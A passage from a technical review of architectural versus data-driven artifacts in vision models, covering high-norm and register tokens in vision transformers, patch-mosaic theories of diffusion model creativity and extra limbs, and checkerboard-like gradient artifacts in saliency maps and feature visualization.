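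They found such "register neurons" by locating the high-norm patches in many images and averaging each neuron's activation there. Then, while the model was processing an image, they took the ten most active neurons, copied each one's highest activation to a token of their choice, and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen token. They could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

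If the chosen token is an extra one that starts as a vector of zeros, it becomes a test-time register. The table compares test-time registers with trained registers in DINOv2-L.

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score (ADE20k) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Correct boxes with LOST | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
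| Overlap of attention map with object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The test-time register gave most of the benefit of trained registers without retraining. Trained registers lowered the last score, so a cleaner-looking attention map does not necessarily outline the object better.

The intervention also confirms that a patch loses its local content when it becomes a high-norm token. OpenAI's CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving the high norms onto the patches that contained the word reduced the success rate to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word in the image (7.6%).

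These experiments identify the immediate cause of the high norms, a few neurons that determine which tokens get them. They also show that the high-norm tokens do not have to be image patches. The model does need something in their place, since setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP-B's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%.

Jiang and colleagues then added a fixed key k′ and a fixed value v′ to each head, so that the output for token i became

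y_i = a_i′ v′ + Σⱼ a_ij v_j,

with softmax weights that sum to 1 over the real tokens and the extra key together. They set k′ and v′ to the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. This attention bias is the same for every image, so it cannot store anything about the image that the model is processing.

### What registers and high-norm patches encode

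*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar result with trained registers. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, only one of the four registers had extremely large values, and it received most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. Replacing every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. In the largest model, accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

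Registers nevertheless contain information about individual images. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained networks to reconstruct images from the tokens of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Reconstructions from four registers alone kept some of the color and texture but lost most of the objects. A linear model could predict 0.735 of the variation in mean color from the average patch vector alone, and 0.820 with the registers added.

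They also kept all of an image's patch tokens and replaced its registers with those from a recolored version. The average color of the reconstruction moved about halfway toward the recolored version. This is good evidence that a decoder can use what the registers contain, but it does not show that the original vision transformer does.

*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this coarse content to reduce hallucinations in models that describe images. The method compares the model's normal predictions with those it makes from test-time registers instead of patches, and suppresses words given too much probability in the register-based predictions. The hallucination score was 19.7 with registers and 25.0 with randomly chosen patches in their place.

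Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) compared register tokens with high-norm patch tokens in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features, on layer 8 of DINOv2-Small with and without registers. Another model described the image patches that activated each feature most. Register features mostly corresponded to objects and other high-level concepts, while features of high-norm patches mostly corresponded to background and texture. Removing the five most active features from the registers reduced the similarity of the model's representation to the original by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for high-norm patches.

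This contrast is weaker than it looks. DINOv2-Small has no real outliers, so the "high-norm patches" in the experiment were just the 2.37% with the largest norms. That may be why they seemed so unimportant and seemed to contain texture, whereas the high-norm tokens of larger models contain class information.

The large effect of the registers also depends little on their most prominent features. Removing the five least active features caused almost the same reduction, 47.05%. Replacing one register with its average had a negligible effect, but replacing two reduced the similarity by about half. Varma and colleagues conclude that large disturbances cause a general failure, whatever the removed features represent. The experiment thus supports a stabilizing role for registers more than a division between objects and texture.

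### Weighing the explanations

Darcet and colleagues attribute high-norm tokens to a lack of storage space in the model. The class information in these tokens and its transfer to registers support this explanation. But predicting the class from a token with a linear model shows only that the token contains the information, not that the vision transformer uses it. The experiments with fixed registers and attention biases suggest that classification hardly depends on this information. Other tasks, such as segmentation, may still use it, but neither experiment tested them.

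Softmax normalization better explains why a constant is enough, since a token with a nearly constant key and value can take a head's unneeded attention weight. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) offers some support from trained image models. A learned bias increasingly matched the query-independent part of the attention pattern, with a correlation of about 0.98 in the last layer.

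Softmax does not seem to be the whole explanation for high norms. If it were, an attention bias present from the start of training should prevent them. Such a bias did prevent massive activations in GPT-2, a small language model. But when *DINOv3* (2025) tested it on a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, some high-norm patches remained, whereas four registers removed them. The table adds results for DINOv2-L from *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), with segmentation scores for ADE20k.

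| Remedy | DINOv3: ImageNet | DINOv3: segmentation | DINOv2-L: ImageNet | DINOv2-L: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 53.2 | 85.3% | 45.7 |
| Four registers | 86.6% | 53.0 | 85.3% | 45.6 |
| Attention bias | 86.5% | 52.7 | 85.4% | 46.2 |

The differences are small, and the larger model segmented images best without any remedy. High-norm tokens evidently hurt performance on these benchmarks much less than they hurt LOST's, perhaps because a linear layer can learn to ignore them.

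Softmax also cannot explain why some models have no high-norm tokens. Masked autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, use the same attention, but Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in them. They suggest this is because the training objective is purely local and does not require a summary of the image.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, focus on the training objective. They argue that because a label describes the whole image and most patches are background, the model takes a shortcut and spreads information about the object into the background, which they call lazy aggregation. To measure it, they check whether the patch whose vector is most similar to the summary vector lies inside the box around the object.

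| Model | High norms | Most similar patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | yes | 42.7% |
| With registers | no | 41.5% |
| With selective pooling | no | 55.1% |
| ResNet, a convolutional network | no | 68.4% |

Registers removed the high norms but not the bias toward background. The paper's own remedy, selective pooling, reduced both. It uses a stability score to choose which patches to average for each entry of the summary vector.

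Shi and colleagues infer that high norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation. The timing is consistent with this, since the preference for background was present from the beginning of training, while DINOv2's high norms appeared only after a third of it. But DINO has the same preference, with a score of about 45%, and no high norms, so the preference does not always lead to them. Selective pooling is also indirect evidence about the objective, because it changes the architecture but keeps the same training labels.

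A global objective does not always produce high-norm tokens. DINO has a global objective but lacks them, while DINOv2 has them even though it adds a loss on individual patches. Model size and length of training must also matter, at least within the DINOv2 family.

The most plausible account combines these causes. Softmax makes a constant target for attention useful, and a few feed-forward neurons create one on patches whose content the model can do without. Whether high-norm tokens develop depends on the objective, the model's size and the length of training, but nobody has yet measured how much each factor matters. Baxevanakis and colleagues also consider the origin of the high norms an open question.

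## Telling an architectural artifact from one learned from data

The dispute over high-norm tokens shows how hard it can be to trace an artifact to a single cause. Experiments so far have used five tests to separate the effects of the modules from those of the training data. Each test rules out some explanations but leaves others open.

### Five tests

One test is whether the pattern appears before training. If it does, as with the untrained image generators, neither the training images nor the optimizer caused it, though the rule for drawing the random weights might have. A pattern that appears only during training can still depend on the modules. Attention sinks, for example, form only during training but disappear when ReLU replaces softmax.

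Another test is to retrain with new seeds and new data. If a pattern appears every time, like the peaks in the codec trained four times, it is not specific to one run or dataset. But it may still come from something the datasets share. Neighboring pixels have similar values in practically every set of photographs, for example, so switching sets cannot rule that out as the cause.

Swapping one module and retraining the network gives more direct evidence. Retraining is essential because an unfamiliar module can itself disrupt a trained network. If the pattern disappears after retraining, the original module was necessary to produce it. The module may not be sufficient, since a small softmax transformer had a much weaker attention sink when only its training objective changed. The swap may also change the number of weights or the speed of learning, and either could affect the pattern.

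It also helps to check whether the pattern sits where the module's settings predict. A precise match is strong evidence that the module caused the pattern, especially if someone calculated the position before looking. The match could still be a coincidence. For example, three doublings of resolution can leave a grid that repeats every eight pixels, but a generator could also have learned such a grid from training photographs saved as JPEGs, which are compressed in blocks of 8×8 pixels.

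If the pattern is absent from the training data, the network cannot have copied it from there. The network may still have learned it from the training objective or a discriminator, or the pattern may appear because the network has not learned enough. If the pattern is present in the data, the modules may still contribute to it.

The checkerboard does well on all five tests. Extra limbs are harder to classify. Diffusion models are known for drawing hands with too many fingers and people with too many arms. Extra fingers and arms are rare in photographs, so the models are not copying them. The remaining possible causes are the architecture, the statistics of the images and incomplete learning.

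### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network called the denoiser receives a noisy image z and estimates the clean image behind it. During training, it sees clean images with added noise of standard deviation σ, and the objective penalizes the squared error of its estimate. For a training set x₁, x₂, and so on, the estimate with the lowest possible error is a weighted average of the training images:

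D(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The weight wᵢ is the probability that z is a noisy version of image i. When σ is large, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is a blur of the whole training set. As σ shrinks, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. As z gets closer to one training image, that image gains weight and pulls z more strongly toward it. The process therefore ends at a copy of a training image.

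Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. If black pixels have the value −1 and white pixels +1, the formula gives the same estimate at every pixel,

D(z) = tanh(S/σ²),

where S is the sum of all the pixels in z. For S = 3, this is 0.32 when σ = 3 and 0.995 when σ = 1. The whole picture becomes white if the starting noise has a positive sum and black if it has a negative one.

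A network that did its training task perfectly could therefore never produce a new image. Real diffusion models do, so their denoisers must fall short of the optimum in some useful way.

### From copies to a patch mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli argue that convolution prevents the network from reaching the optimum. They derive the best denoiser that is both local and shift equivariant.

Under a squared error, the best estimate of a pixel is its average clean value given everything the denoiser can see. A local denoiser sees only a window around the pixel, so it compares this window with the corresponding patch of each training image, not with the whole image. An equivariant denoiser also cannot tell where in the image the window is, so it has to compare the window with patches from every position. For pixel p, the result is

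D_p(z) = Σ_u w_u u₀, with w_u proportional to exp(−‖z_p − u‖²/2σ²).

Here z_p is the window around p, u runs over all training patches of the same size, and u₀ is the center pixel of u. The weights again sum to 1.

An equivariant model without locality would produce only shifted copies of training images. Adding locality lets the model combine patches from different images and place any patch anywhere. A local model without equivariance would also combine patches from different images, but it would keep each patch in its original place.

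In the black-and-white example with 3×3 windows, S becomes the sum of the nine pixels around p. Each pixel's color now depends on its own neighborhood, so distant parts of the picture can end up with different colors. In a finished picture, every pixel must have the majority color of its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide work because every window then has at least six pixels of its center's color. If a 32×32 image wraps around at the edges, each of its 16 pairs of adjacent columns can be black or white, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such pictures from a training set of two.

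For training sets in general, Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each final pixel equals the center pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

### The match with trained networks

To test the theory, they gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The theory does not predict the size of the window, so they measured it in the trained networks, where it shrank to 3×3 pixels as the noise decreased.

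The table shows the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The ResNet is a small convolutional network with eight layers.

| Training images | Network | Local and equivariant | Local only | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (various objects) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
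| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The U-Net trained on faces is the only case where the formula without equivariance fits better. Its receptive field covers the whole 32×32 image, so it can determine each pixel's position from the borders, which helps when eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The ResNet's receptive field is only 17 pixels wide, so it cannot do this near the center, and the faces it generated were less well structured.

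The FashionMNIST networks drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, which are mistakes much like extra limbs. The formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute them to the small windows late in denoising. In roughly the last third, the windows were less than about five pixels wide, so two areas farther apart than that could each turn into a trouser leg without any information about the other.

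This is good evidence that locality produces such errors in small convolutional networks. It is more speculative that locality also explains the errors in photographs of hands, because the large models that generate them also use attention and work on latents. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* adds that local denoisers work early and late in denoising but necessarily fail in a narrow stage in between. If the number of limbs depends on that stage, small windows at the end of denoising would be only part of the problem.

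Zero padding at the image borders also gives the mosaic some large-scale order, because a window that includes padding can match only training patches at the same distance from the edge. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet on digits with wrap-around padding instead, both its outputs and the formula's looked more like textures than digits.

The match is weaker for the U-Net with attention, as expected, since attention can connect any two positions. That network's images fell into three groups. Some closely resembled the mosaic and were just as incoherent, while others were coherent but looked little like it. Images in the largest group looked like a coherent object cut out of the mosaic, with the background smoothed. Attention may thus repair some of the inconsistencies that locality causes, but the theory does not yet describe how.

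### The case for pixel correlations

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) accept that locality is important but attribute it to the training images. They point out that U-Nets usually have receptive fields as large as the image, and that diffusion transformers, which have no built-in locality, also generate new images.

Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the noisy image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together in the training set. It then multiplies each component by

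λ²/(λ² + σ²),

where λ² is the component's variance. Strong patterns pass through almost unchanged, while the filter suppresses patterns weaker than the noise. No convolution is involved.

Two pixels are enough to show how locality arises. Suppose each has a variance of 1. The table shows how much weight the filter gives each noisy pixel when it estimates the first pixel.

| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second pixel |
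|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The second pixel helps only if it is correlated with the first, and it matters much less when there is little noise. In photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the filter depends mainly on a neighborhood that shrinks as the noise decreases. This shrinking follows from the data here, whereas Kamb and Ganguli had to measure it in trained networks.

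Lukoianov and colleagues measured sensitivity fields, which show how strongly one output pixel depends on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar fields, which both resembled the Wiener filter. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centered faces, a U-Net's fields were not local. They varied from pixel to pixel and followed facial features, for example by linking the two eyes.

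In their most convincing experiment, they added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random color each time, and trained a new U-Net. This made all the pixels of the W vary together. At low noise, the U-Net's sensitivity field took the shape of a W. The convolutional network had learned to use distant pixels because the added W made them informative.

The experiment shows that correlations can determine the sensitivity field of a network with a large receptive field. Architecture still sets a limit, since a network with a 17-pixel receptive field could not have used a wider W. In their revised abstract, which is more cautious than the first version, Lukoianov and colleagues write that architectures influence image quality, but that their primary role is to capture locality already present in the data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) takes the same view and argues that masking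 during training changes a model's locality by suppressing excessive correlations caused by having too few images.

### Similar errors in different architectures

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, compared two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, with the perfect denoiser. All four came close to it at very low and very high noise, but deviated from it in similar ways at intermediate levels. The sensitivity of the convolutional network they examined most closely was also local. A 3×3 patch accounted for half of the sensitivity at a noise level of 0.03, and a 13×13 patch accounted for half at a level of 30.

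They say all image denoisers share a local inductive bias. This bias cannot come from convolution alone, because the transformers behaved similarly. But the four networks also had the same training images and objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these was responsible.

The two sides also disagree about how well their formulas match real networks. Lukoianov and colleagues modified Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula by dropping equivariance and using the Wiener filter to choose which pixels to compare. On CIFAR-10, their version reached an r² of 0.589, compared with 0.408 for the Wiener filter and 0.303 for the original formula. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests on CIFAR-10, the original had scored 0.90 or more for networks without attention.

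Differences between the networks probably explain part of this gap. Kamb and Ganguli left out normalization layers because they can spread information across the whole image, so their networks fit the assumption of locality unusually well. The two papers may also compute r² differently, since the perfect denoiser scores below zero on CIFAR-10 in one and about 0.4 in the other.

*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) tests the rival formulas against the same trained networks. The table shows r² for images generated from the same noise.

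| Method | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Square patches with equivariance (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.66 | – | – |
| Patches based on network sensitivity (Niedoba and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patches based on correlations (Lukoianov and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
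| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The Wiener filter matches or beats the patch formulas on this measure, which suggests that correlations matter. However, patches based on correlations do worst on animal faces, a specialized dataset where they should have had an advantage. By mean squared error, the Wiener filter is also worse than the best patch formulas on CIFAR-10. None of the methods comes close to a second trained network, so both theories still fail to explain much of what these networks do.

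### Changing the network but not the images

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces, started them from the same noise and changed one architectural setting at a time.

| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | new and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | mostly copies of training images |
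| Two pooling layers | highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | blurred faces |
| Wrap-around padding | faces that ignore position |

The images were the same throughout, so the data alone cannot explain these differences. Locality alone cannot explain them either, because the versions with fewer channels or different padding had the same receptive field as the standard one. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture's bias fits the data. However, copying is much easier with so few training images than it would be in a large model, and the evidence consists of sample pictures, not measurements.

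The architecture also provably determines which statistics of the data matter. A linear denoiser generates images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training set, so two datasets with the same mean and covariance produce the same distribution of images, however different the datasets look. Correlations fully determine the result only when the denoiser is linear. Real denoisers are nonlinear, so correlations alone may not explain what they generate.

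### Discrete diffusion

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the patch formula to models whose pixels take only a few values, with noise that replaces some pixel values at random. The weight of a training patch is proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the number of pixels that differ from the window and β grows as the noise decreases.

Convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images in which each pixel was reduced to one of eight values. Their prediction of a pixel's most likely value matched the formula's 92.24% of the time with 3×3 windows, 89.12% with 5×5 windows and 82.48% with 7×7 windows. There are 8⁴⁹ possible 7×7 patches, so a training set contains almost none of them, and the network has to make predictions for the rest in some other way.

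Locality and equivariance alone did not explain the behavior of models that hide pixels instead of replacing them. The optimal denoiser for these models uses only training patches that match all the visible pixels exactly, so it produces no output when there are none, whereas trained networks still do. Bechara and colleagues suggest that this is because a network's finite outputs cannot reproduce an all-or-nothing rule. A softer rule with one fitted parameter matched the networks much better in most of their tests.

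These networks were local by design, so the results confirm the effect of a hard constraint but do not show where locality comes from in a U-Net or transformer whose output at each pixel can depend on the whole image.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that a perfect denoiser copies its training images and that locality helps real denoisers produce new ones. They disagree about whether the locality comes from convolution or from correlations between pixels. They also disagree about equivariance. Adding it improved the match in most of Kamb and Ganguli's tests, but Lukoianov and colleagues found no benefit in their formula.

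The results for extra limbs on the five tests are mixed.

| Test | Result for extra limbs |
|---|---|
| Appears before training | no useful result, because an untrained network draws no limbs |
| Survives new seeds and data | probably, but the datasets have similar correlations |
| Disappears with one module swapped | no clean test yet |
| Sits where the module's settings predict | only after measuring the window in the trained network |
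| Absent from the training data | almost certainly for three-legged trousers |

The second row is based on the similarity between different models' outputs. In Lukoianov and colleagues' experiments, the r² between images from two U-Nets with different seeds was 0.852 on CIFAR-10 and 0.981 on faces. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* cites a finding that even models trained on separate parts of a dataset often generate nearly identical images from the same noise. An extra leg is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

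A decisive experiment would change the architecture and the correlations independently. One could rearrange the pixels of every photograph in a dataset in the same way, then train a U-Net and a transformer on both the original and the rearranged images. The transformer should treat each pixel as a separate token with a learned position, so that the original arrangement gives it no advantage. If correlations alone matter, both networks should learn equally scattered sensitivity fields, and their images should look equally good once the pixels are put back in place. If convolution matters, the U-Net should do clearly worse on the rearranged images.

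The U-Net would probably do worse, since the untrained network in the deep image prior experiments took much longer to fit a shuffled photograph than an intact one. That outcome would suggest that the architecture determines how easily a network learns to use the pixels that correlations make useful. Settling the question of extra limbs would also require training both networks on ordinary pictures of clothes until they reached similar denoising errors, then counting how often each generates trousers with three legs.

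Making an existing transformer local takes less compute than retraining. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by restricting each image token's attention to a small radius in two pretrained models, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3. If the restricted models drew extra limbs more often, this would support locality, but not convolution, as the cause. It would also be weaker evidence than the same result from retrained models.

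### Whether more data corrects a mismatch

The best-known evidence that data can replace a built-in bias comes from image classification. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with convolutional networks. When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularization, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it caught up with the convolutional networks and then overtook them.

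Convolution builds in useful assumptions, which helps most when images are scarce. A transformer can learn similar regularities from enough examples. But this comparison concerned accuracy, and more training does not necessarily remove artifacts. DINOv2's high-norm tokens appeared only after a third of training, and aliasing in latent diffusion models grew as training went on.

More data also cannot remove a hard limit. In the black-and-white example, a million more copies of the two images would leave the local formula unchanged, and it would still produce stripes. Bechara and colleagues found that their networks matched the patch formula more closely as the training set grew.

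Copying is different, because more data clearly helps to prevent it. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, review evidence that the number of training steps before a diffusion model starts to copy its training images grows in proportion to their number. In their own experiments with 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, larger sets delayed copying and improved the best image quality. With a very large dataset, training ends long before copying would begin.

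This offers an explanation of why models generate new images, and it does not depend on convolution. Marion and Wu think researchers have essentially solved why large models don't copy their training images, and that the harder question is what the models learn before copying starts. They used only U-Nets because it is difficult to compare architectures fairly, so their results do not show how much the architecture contributes to what the models learn.

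Whether more data would fix extra limbs therefore depends on the network. A U-Net whose receptive field covers the whole image could learn from enough examples that trousers have two legs, but a network whose windows are too small to contain both legs would probably keep making the mistake, however many examples it was trained on.

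## Gradient artifacts in saliency maps and feature visualization

Modules can leave patterns in a network's gradients as well as in its output. This affects two common ways of interpreting image classifiers. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the score S of a class, as measured by the gradient

g(i) = ∂S/∂x(i),

where x(i) is the value of pixel i. Feature visualization uses gradients to change an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network, which gives an idea of what that part responds to. Both methods rely on backpropagation, which starts at the output and passes the gradient back through each module in turn.

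Saliency maps often look like scattered specks, many of them in the background, when ideally they would highlight the object that the network recognized.

### How modules pass gradients backward

A strided convolution computes y(n) = Σ h(m) x(sn + m), so input i affects output n through the weight h(i − sn). If g_y(n) is the gradient at output n, the chain rule gives the gradient at input i:

g_x(i) = Σₙ h(i − sn) g_y(n).

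This is exactly a transposed convolution of g_y, so the overlap arithmetic for image generators also applies to gradients.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which a 2×2 kernel with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is applied with a stride of 2 to a 16×16 image whose pixels are all 1. Every output is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the output is uniform, but the gradient of the sum of all outputs is not. The table shows the top left corner of the gradient.

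| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, and for one pixel in four that weight is −1. Because the operation is linear, the gradient is the same for every image. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by each of the four weights, each in a different window, and would have a gradient of 2.

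Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest input in each window. If a 2×2 window contains 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the pixel with 0.51 gets all of the gradient and the others get none, although they are almost as bright. Average pooling would give each pixel a quarter. The position of the largest input depends on the image, so max pooling produces a less regular pattern than a strided convolution does.

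Max pooling adds variation to the gradient it passes back. If a gradient of 1 arrives at every 2×2 window, max pooling passes back a map in which one pixel in four is 1 and the rest are 0. The mean of the map is ¼, so the constant component has a power of 1/16, while the mean squared value is ¼. Three quarters of the power is therefore in differences between pixels, regardless of which pixel in each window was the maximum. The incoming gradient had no such differences, and average pooling would have passed back a constant.

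### DeepDream and adversarial training

DeepDream is a form of feature visualization that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an image. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* compares DeepDream with and without jitter, which means applying the network at a slightly different position at each step. The version without jitter had severe artifacts, and jitter reduced them.

Jitter works because the grid is tied to the positions where the network applies its filters. With a stride of 2, moving the image by one pixel swaps the pixels that get large gradients with those that get small ones. Over many steps, these differences partly cancel, while the image's features move with it and keep building up. Some of the remaining artifacts were checkerboards, but others were less organized high-frequency patterns, which Odena and colleagues believed came from max pooling.

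A discriminator's gradients can also create a grid pattern in its generator's images, because the generator learns from those gradients how to change its pixels. Odena and colleagues tested this with a generator that had no bias for or against checkerboards. When the first layer of the discriminator had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the pattern was very mild. A grid in a generated image is therefore not proof that the generator's upsampling caused it.

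"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" suggests that uneven gradients might make networks easier to fool, since a small change to the few most influential pixels could have a large effect, but it does not test this idea. Its evidence on gradients consists of sample images, which show that the patterns exist but not how much each module contributes.

### Gradient spectra at each layer

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured the contribution of individual modules by computing the spectrum of the gradient at each layer, from the prediction back to the image, and summarizing it by the slope of a fitted line. A steep downward slope means the gradient has little power at high frequencies.

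In ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly stable between them. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same profile, so training cannot be the main cause. Replacing the downsampling modules with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies. However, this removed both strided convolutions and max pooling, so it does not show which mattered more.

VGG16 gives clearer evidence because it downsamples only by max pooling. Each pooling layer added high frequencies to the gradient, and the convolutions between them seemed to smooth it again. Average pooling instead lowered the high-frequency power below its level after the convolutions. Max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. The effect thus depends on skipping positions as well as on selecting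 the maximum.

Even with average pooling, the ResNet50 gradients still had a slight rise at the highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that striding may be responsible. This is plausible because the backward pass of average pooling amounts to nearest-neighbor enlargement, which does not fully remove the copies of other frequencies.

### What filtering gains

If high frequencies in the gradient are mostly artifacts, a low-pass filter should improve saliency maps. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with FORGrad, a method that removes frequencies above a cutoff. They chose the cutoff separately for each network and each type of map using 1,280 images, then tested it on other images.

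Both steps used a score called faithfulness,

F = I − D.

The deletion score D is the average probability of the class as pixels are removed from the image, starting with those the map ranks most important. The insertion score I is the average probability as pixels are added in the same order to an empty or blurred image. A good map should make the probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a higher F is better.

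The next table shows faithfulness before and after filtering. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and VarGrad measures how much gradients vary when noise is added. RISE hides random regions of the image and records how the prediction changes, without using gradients.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
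|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| RISE (no gradients) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering brought some gradient methods close to RISE in faithfulness, in a small fraction of the time. On ResNet50, 100 plain gradient maps took less than a second, while RISE took over ten minutes. But VarGrad got slightly worse on two networks and Integrated Gradients lost a third of its score on ConvNeXt, so the claim that filtering consistently improves faithfulness is too strong.

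### Transformers without max pooling

Vision transformers have no max pooling, yet their gradients also contain artifacts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared gradient-based maps from two ResNets and a vision transformer with 16×16 patches, and found a visible patch grid in the transformer's maps. *DAVE* (2026) proposes splitting a transformer's gradient into parts to suppress artifacts from both the patches and the attention layers.

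Vision transformers use striding in the layer that turns patches into tokens, a convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch width. Its backward pass therefore produces separate blocks side by side, with no overlap to smooth the borders between them. This conflicts with Muzellec and colleagues' explanation that filtering helps vision transformers less partly because they lack striding. The gradient can also vary within a patch, so the patch size need not limit the map's resolution, although *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* says it does. In this transformer, ViT-B/16, a 16×16 color patch contains 768 numbers, and the token vector also has 768 entries.

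*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that gradient maps for Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, have a fine texture aligned with those windows, but presents this as an impression and not a measurement. The benchmark attributes a coarser pattern in Grad-CAM maps to the way the method enlarges its output. Grad-CAM computes importance from the network's last feature map, which has only 7×7 positions in three transformers, so enlarging the result turns each position into a block 32 pixels wide. Two of the three don't have shifted windows like Swin's but show the same or stronger blocks, which suggests that the enlargement causes them.

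Max pooling is therefore one of several sources of gradient artifacts. The small gain from filtering in transformers still fits the view that downsampling in convolutional networks is an especially strong source.

### Differentiation as a high-pass filter

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, argue that differentiation itself exaggerates high frequencies, whatever the modules are. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so it multiplies each wave by its frequency. Take a network output that depends on one pixel value x as

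f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x).

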